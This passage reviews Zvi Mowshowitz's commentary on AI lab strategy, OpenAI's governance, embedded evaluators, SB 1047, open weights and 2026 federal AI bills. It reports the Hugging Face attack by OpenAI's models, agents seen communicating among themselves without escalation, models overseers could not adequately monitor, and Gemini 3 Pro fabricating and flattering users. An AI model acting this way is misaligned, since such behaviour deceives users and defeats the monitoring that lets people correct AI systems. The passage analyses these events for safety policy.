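Mowshowitz disagrees most with the belief behind the strategy, that good practice can make the risks very small, which he calls the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment". He agrees that careless developers can make things much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. He does not expect this to hold for superintelligence, for the reasons behind his high p(doom), and he complains that Amodei asserts the belief more than he argues for it. He thinks Amodei has to believe it, because nothing else would justify the strategy.

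Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier also speeds up its rivals' progress towards superintelligence. It pushes them towards better practices too, but Mowshowitz calls the "top" of this race "woefully inadequate". Suppose that unrestrained development carries a 70% risk of catastrophe. If Anthropic's practices would reduce that to 10% wherever companies adopted them, spreading them would be worth some extra speed. If they would reduce it only to 65%, another year or two for research might well be worth more than spreading them. Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree mostly about which of these cases is closer to the truth, and Anthropic's past sacrifices are not evidence for either.

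Mowshowitz also says Amodei admits that a company can race to the top from second place or a tie for first. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's remark that safety is impossible from second place. Amodei could reply that influence declines with rank but doesn't vanish, which is roughly what he told Calvin. If so, Anthropic could slow down a little and keep most of its influence.

Mowshowitz is friendlier about policy in his reply. He strongly agrees with Amodei that states should remain free to go further than a federal law and that AI companies should stay liable for harm.

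### OpenAI's board and the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its board was supposed to put the mission ahead of profit. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Mowshowitz argued at the time that the fight was over control of the board, not AI safety as many people thought, and that it began when Altman tried to remove a board member, Helen Toner.

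In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation and left the nonprofit with about a quarter of the shares. Mowshowitz called this potentially the largest theft in human history, because the nonprofit had been entitled to any profits above the caps on investors' returns. OpenAI answered that a stake then worth about $130 billion made the nonprofit one of the best-funded charities ever. The nonprofit also kept a safety committee with power over the company's releases.

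The alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined that committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. He asked people to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

By then OpenAI had published its account of the Hugging Face attack. It called the models' actions unintended and promised tighter security for its research systems, more monitoring of models' reasoning, changes to training and a central process for handling incidents. It also argued that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the attack.

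*OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the company credit for some of these steps but says that it wrongly treats the problem as "mostly prosaic". OpenAI's account contained almost none of the models' reasoning and none of the staff's. This omission mattered because OpenAI had disclosed that on several occasions, including one in late May, a team had noticed its agents communicating with one another. The team decided not to interfere and did not report it to anyone more senior. The next day, in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Mowshowitz said he had been disappointed by the lack of reflection on decisions, safety culture and the approach to alignment.

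OpenAI's point about guardrails is fair, since a monitor that stops an attack is useful regardless of why the model attempted it. But it does not explain why staff who saw a warning sign let the work continue, and better software may not change what they do next time.

Mowshowitz has also praised OpenAI. In his September post *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he welcomed an "excellent warning" by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By Mowshowitz's summary, Pachocki expects AI to begin improving itself within a few years, thinks nobody is prepared, and says OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary. This goes further than Anthropic's current policy in one respect, but it gives no threshold for when holding back would be necessary. In the same post, Mowshowitz called it alarming that overseers could not adequately monitor OpenAI's Astra model. More recently, he praised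 an OpenAI essay on keeping people in control of the future. He also welcomed OpenAI's release of perplexity figures, which measure how well a model predicts text and could help outsiders track the pace of progress.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The attack strengthened the case for embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors who work inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee. Outside testers have usually seen only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that pre-release tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, hoped to do embedded evaluation itself, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

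Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access, and on 12 September Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. His pledge is about as clear an example of the race to the top as Amodei could ask for. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, on narrower terms than Altman had pledged.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Terms |
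|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

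Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the access as "scoped", although the team may publicly explain the limits it worked under. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also sets out the conditions for its staff.

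In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he called all four good choices and said people should be glad, since nobody had forced OpenAI to do this, but he said it did not meet Altman's commitment. Goodfire's part looked to him much like contract work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise found the programme much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. OpenAI said it was fulfilling commitments it had made under a White House accord. Mowshowitz found that plausible, but he suspected a retreat because OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge. He hopes the pilot will lead to full access.

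An employee who sees something worrying can ask a colleague about it and investigate further based on the answer. Evaluators with a fixed scope may not be able to do this, and in May one team had the important evidence but did not pass it on.

### Google DeepMind

Mowshowitz's main complaint about Google DeepMind is that it publishes safety information late and in a form that is hard to use. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it took about three weeks to publish a model card, its version of a system card. Google said that the release was experimental and that documentation would come with general availability. But the public could already use the model, so calling it experimental did little to reduce any risk.

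Google published a report on Gemini 3 Pro under its safety framework in November 2025. Mowshowitz found the report highly frustrating to read because Google withheld important information or made it hard to find. He called the model excellent and did not believe it posed a catastrophic danger, but he thought it was seriously misaligned in everyday use because it made things up and told users what seemed likely to win their approval.

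Google had meanwhile broadened the framework, adding deceptive AI to the risks it covers in February 2025 and harmful manipulation that September. Mowshowitz, though, sees limited use in a longer list of dangers if readers cannot see how close a model came to each one.

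## Regulation and open weights

AI companies can loosen their own safety frameworks when keeping a promise becomes expensive. SB 1047, the California bill that Mowshowitz defended through most of 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to publish a safety plan and follow it, and would have let the state sue those that didn't. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

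### What SB 1047 would have required

Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, from August 2024, goes through the final text clause by clause. The bill covered a new model only if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 computing operations, at a cost of more than $100 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the number of operations but not the dollar figure, which would only rise with inflation. Computing keeps getting cheaper, so Mowshowitz expected the dollar figure to decide most cases. Many people never understood that officials could not lower it. He had heard of an informal survey in which only about a quarter of respondents were confident of this.

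Developers of covered models had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Such cyberattacks also counted if they did at least $500 million of damage. The term also covered casualties or damage on the same scale caused by an AI that acted with little supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it, so providing information that anyone could easily find elsewhere did not count. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of American negligence law, which requires the care a sensible person would take after weighing costs and benefits but does not require proof that a product is safe.

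Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, and write a safety plan describing the tests, the safeguards and the conditions for a shutdown. It had to publish the plan with trade secrets and other sensitive details removed, follow it, review it every year and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor. It had 72 hours to report a safety incident. Employees could take concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, and the developer could not retaliate.

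If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the Attorney General could seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the first fine would be at most $10 million, or 2% of the minimum damage that counted as critical harm. Damages were a larger financial threat, but negligent companies already owe those under existing law.

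The bill also assigned responsibility when one firm altered another's model. If a firm fine-tuned a model (trained it further), the original developer remained responsible for the result unless the fine-tuning passed both $10 million and 3 × 10^25 operations. Suppose a firm fine-tunes an open model that cost its developer $150 million, at a time when 10^18 operations cost 30 cents. If the firm spends $9.5 million, the original developer remains responsible. If it spends $10.5 million, it uses 3.5 × 10^25 operations and passes both thresholds. The new version is then the firm's own covered model, and the firm needs its own plan, tests and audits. If 10^18 operations cost a dollar, responsibility would not move until the firm had spent $30 million.

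Below the $10 million threshold, the original developer was liable only if its own lack of care had caused or materially enabled the harm. But removing the safeguards from an open model costs far less than that, so the developer would usually have had to plan for it.

### Why Mowshowitz supported the bill

Mowshowitz called SB 1047 "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get". He valued it mostly because it would let outsiders see how developers planned to keep their models safe and what the tests had found, in time to object. He thought it was too early for detailed technical rules, and the bill's standard of reasonable care let companies choose their own methods. He also thought waiting was dangerous. The leading companies expected human-level AI within three to five years, and he warned opponents that they would like a law written after a disaster "a hell of a lot less".

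Legislators had weakened the bill that August, often in ways Anthropic had suggested. Mowshowitz welcomed the removal of a clause that would have made sellers of computing power charge uniform public prices, because he thought it could distort the market. He was sorry to lose the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office, because he thought government badly needed people who understood these models.

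He also found it "rather scary" that large fines could now come only after harm or an imminent threat, when the harm might be a catastrophe. Anthropic had asked for a change of this kind in a letter quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, saying the bill should focus on "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes". Mowshowitz concluded that the amendments had reduced the bill's benefits but reduced its downsides much more, though he would still have preferred a stronger bill.

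Newsom wrote in his veto message that the bill covered only the most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. Mowshowitz thought the veto was a mistake. He had already argued in the guide that the cost of computing was the best available sign that a model might be dangerous, and that the bill used it only to determine who had to run the tests.

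Newsom's objection looked stronger four months later, in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open reasoning model. DeepSeek said the final training run of R1's base model cost less than $6 million. R1 caused no catastrophe, but it showed that a very capable model could cost far less than $100 million.

### The dispute with Dean Ball

Ball's objections in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* were to the version of early 2024, and the amendments dealt with some of them.

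| Ball's objection | Mowshowitz's answer | What the final text did |
|---|---|---|
| The bill covers any model that performs as well as one trained with 10^26 operations, so it will reach start-ups as computing gets cheaper | No open model was close, and only firms like Meta and Mistral might have to worry | Set a $100 million minimum, which mostly meets the objection |
| Developers face a long list of duties before training | A developer who cannot show safety in advance can certify the model after training | Moved specific tests to just before release, but kept the plan, security and shutdown duties before training |
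| A developer who wrongly certifies a model as safe risks prison for perjury | His first critique did not mention this | Removed the perjury clause |
| Releasing the weights of a new large model would become practically unlawful | The bill banned no existing open model, and versions built on one were exempt | Exempted copies outside the developer's control from shutdown, but kept the duty of care |
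| Agencies stretch the laws they enforce | Officials and courts apply laws with common sense | Dropped the new regulator, but left courts to decide what is reasonable |

Ball was right about the second point, since the text he quoted listed nine duties that applied before training. He and Mowshowitz also disagreed about whether regulation would damage American leadership in AI, which no amendment could settle. Mowshowitz thought this fear was laughable because American companies innovate under much stricter rules in other industries. Ball replied that he was dissatisfied with American innovation outside software and largely blamed regulation.

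Ball's example of a law enforced as written was nuclear power. As Mowshowitz's guide usefully points out, nuclear regulators demand as much safety as can reasonably be achieved, without weighing the cost, whereas reasonable care requires weighing it. But a company still could not know in advance how a jury would apply reasonable care to the first AI catastrophe, and Mowshowitz admits that "reasonable" ultimately means whatever judges and juries decide.

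Mowshowitz replies that companies already live with this uncertainty, because anyone they negligently harm can sue them today. He adds that if the bill would have made a release illegal, the release was probably negligent anyway. This is a fair answer to people who said the bill would destroy the industry. It is less reassuring to a cautious developer, because published plans and an Attorney General with power to sue make a lawsuit more likely to succeed, which is why Mowshowitz wanted them.

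Mowshowitz does not dismiss critics like Ball altogether. In *RTFB*, his April 2024 review of a much stricter model law with criminal penalties and emergency powers, he conceded that people who raise false alarms about AI bills often point out real problems. A later Lawfare article said that criticisms by Ball and two others weren't exactly wrong, but that SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act were far better than the average AI bill. That comparison matters most if some law is coming anyway. Ball wanted to keep the states out of AI regulation, and in 2024 he and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein called for federal law to override state laws across the whole field, which is known as preemption.

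### Open weights

The amendments did not resolve the argument about open models. If a company finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model, it can withdraw the model or add a safeguard for every user at once. Nobody can recall published weights, and anyone who has them can remove the safeguards with further training.

Many critics said the shutdown clause would ban open models for this reason. Mowshowitz answered that the clause instead favoured open models, because it did not apply to copies the developer no longer controlled. He thought this exemption gave them "a free pass from an important safety requirement" and could be disastrous if people ever needed to shut one down. He also accepted that users get round the safeguards on closed models, and concluded that every developer should test its models on the assumption that users will get round their safeguards.

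Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta opposed SB 1047, defended open weights in a public letter in July 2024. He argued that customers could adapt an open model, keep private data on their own machines and avoid depending on one supplier, and that more people could inspect it for flaws. He also said open release would stop a few companies from holding all the power. He expected criminals to get the models too, but thought larger institutions with more computing power could keep those criminals in check. He doubted that closed development would keep models from China, which he thought could steal them.

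In the guide, published a few weeks later, Mowshowitz does not deny that open models are useful, but asks what happens if Meta cannot stop people from using its Llama models for something catastrophic. He argues that if those people could have done it without Llama, Meta has no problem under the bill. If they needed Llama, and releasing it would be negligent, Meta has "an actual real world problem" to solve before it releases the model.

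Zuckerberg's argument about power is harder for Mowshowitz to answer, because he too fears that a small group could use AI to rule. But Zuckerberg assumes that whoever has more computing power can defend everyone else. This may be true of software, which defenders can repair quickly, but it is much less likely with a new biological virus, which could spread for months before people had a vaccine.

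Mowshowitz does not want to ban open weights in general, but he would block a release if the model gave people a new way to cause mass casualties or $500 million of damage and the developer could not reasonably prevent it. By this test, he was content in 2025 for everyone to have a model as capable as o3. He does not want the law to rely on a particular benchmark, because a developer could easily make a model fail it. Ideally, he would also require Nvidia to put kill switches in its most powerful chips.

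The open models that Chinese companies released in 2025 and 2026 make such a rule much harder to enforce. Mowshowitz told start-ups that leaving California would be pointless, because a model that is open in Texas is also open in California. An open model released in China is likewise open in both states. Cheap Chinese models would also have weakened SB 1047's test for harm. The bill excluded harm from information that people could get from any source other than another covered model. A model that cost less than $100 million to train would have counted as such a source, so each capable one would have made it easier for an American company to argue that its own release added no danger.

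A law like SB 1047 could therefore delay the spread of dangerous abilities only while American closed models were well ahead. Mowshowitz thus has good reason to worry about losing that lead, a concern he repeated in December 2026. A longer delay would need an agreement with China.

### State laws after the veto

California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025. Anthropic endorsed it that September, saying it would formalise what the leading companies already did and fine them for breaking commitments in their published safety frameworks. Smaller companies were exempt. SB 53 has no general duty of reasonable care, so a company that makes fewer commitments has fewer it can be fined for breaking. New York's RAISE Act began closer to SB 1047, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it nearer to SB 53 before she signed it. Mowshowitz supported both laws.

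In 2024 Mowshowitz said he saw no plausible way that rejecting SB 1047 would lead to a better bill. SB 53 fits that prediction, but the federal proposals of 2026 fit it less well, because some would give the government stronger powers than SB 1047 would have. The proposals also partly confirm his warning that an incident would produce demands for tougher laws, although he now agrees with many of those demands.

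### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Under the draft, the Commerce Department, with support from an independent evaluator, could ask a federal court to block a dangerous model. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the model would have to threaten more than $1 billion of damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

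The draft resembled the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than that bill in some ways and weaker in others. He found it "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have overridden so much state law. Hashim (2026) was harsher in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calling the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He said it arguably made a dangerous release even harder to prevent, and feared that passing it would forestall stronger laws.

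Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft. Mowshowitz (2026) answered him point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft put Anthropic's previously published ideas into legislative language and did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz replied that everyone understands a draft bill to be a request, so Anthropic was apparently willing to accept roughly these terms.

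Cimino compared the draft's preemption of state law to federal law on nuclear safety. He said common federal standards made sense for publishing test results and reporting incidents, and that states would keep their laws on child protection, whistleblowers and liability. Some members of Congress would not vote for a bill that put no limits on state or federal regulation. Cimino promised clearer wording to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. Mowshowitz thought this was an improvement but still unacceptable, because Anthropic had said since 2024 that only a very strong federal standard could justify overriding state law, and the draft did not contain one.

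Mowshowitz and Cimino disagreed most about blocking models. Cimino wanted a court to be able to act quickly, as it can over workplace or chemical dangers, but to apply a meaningful standard so that the government could not abuse the power. Mowshowitz answered that the government should be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards, because a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He noted that even under the workplace safety law, a court can issue a temporary order without telling the employer beforehand.

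He took the risk of abuse seriously. In his view, the government had already treated Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 this way, without a formal procedure, and had permanently damaged relations with allies. He thought a formal power that companies could quickly challenge would be safer for everyone. The draft also let the company choose the evaluator, who would probably be the government's only source of inside information.

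Cimino pointed out that the damage threshold came from existing California law and agreed it was probably time to reconsider it. Mowshowitz said such thresholds had always been a compromise and that the Hugging Face attack had changed the argument. Nobody died in that attack, so a threshold based on deaths and billions of dollars in damage could miss such warnings unless officials were willing to infer what a more capable model might do next.

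*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) records that safety advocates told reporters they were "viscerally angry". The legal institute LawAI reached a similar but more hopeful conclusion about GAAIA, another 2026 federal draft. It called GAAIA the best attempt so far but opposed passing it as written, and wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

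Mowshowitz became less willing to compromise between 2024 and 2026. In 2024 he said a federal law similar to SB 1047 would ideally be better than a state one, and that it would be good for such a law to replace the California bill. In October 2026 he wrote that he would find the sort of compromise Anthropic proposed unacceptable "even if the terms were good". If Cimino is right about Congress, this position may lead to no federal law. It makes sense only if states keep passing useful laws, or if public alarm soon makes a stronger federal bill possible.

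### Amodei's five principles

In his second essay on pacing the frontier, Dario Amodei proposed five minimum elements for a federal law:

- Companies assess the risks of their own models.
- Outsiders test the models and audit the companies.
- Embedded evaluators get access like an employee's.
- Waiting periods slow the loop in which AI builds better AI.
- The government can delay or stop a release when the safety risk is too great.

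Mowshowitz also agreed with Amodei that the law should leave states mostly free to go further, and leave companies open to lawsuits even when they comply with it. In his reply of 2 December, he provisionally supported three bills on chips and export controls that Amodei had endorsed, but noted that he had not read them in full.

On frontier safety, Mowshowitz would accept federal preemption of state law only for the specific things the federal law covers. He is more open to preemption on ordinary questions such as content labels, deepfakes and child safety. He argues that states need to be able to respond quickly to dangers Congress has not foreseen, while a patchwork of labelling rules mostly causes inconvenience. Parents who think their state protects children better than Congress would may disagree with him about child safety. Anthropic's October draft took nearly the opposite approach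 to Mowshowitz's, leaving child protection to the states and overriding much of their law on frontier models.

Amodei has since moved closer to Mowshowitz's position. In a post of 7 December, which the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) published in translation, he admitted that the draft's preemption clause was too broad and that Anthropic should not have presented the text as if it were a complete bill. He denied that the company had given up on strict regulation and said it would support all five elements, with federal law mainly setting a minimum standard.

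Mowshowitz calls liability vital but says it "cannot do the job on its own", because a company can lose no more than it is worth, however much damage it causes, and nobody would be left to sue if an accident killed everyone. If a company worth $500 billion considered a release with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage would be $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss would be only $500 million. It would therefore go ahead for a profit of $1 billion.
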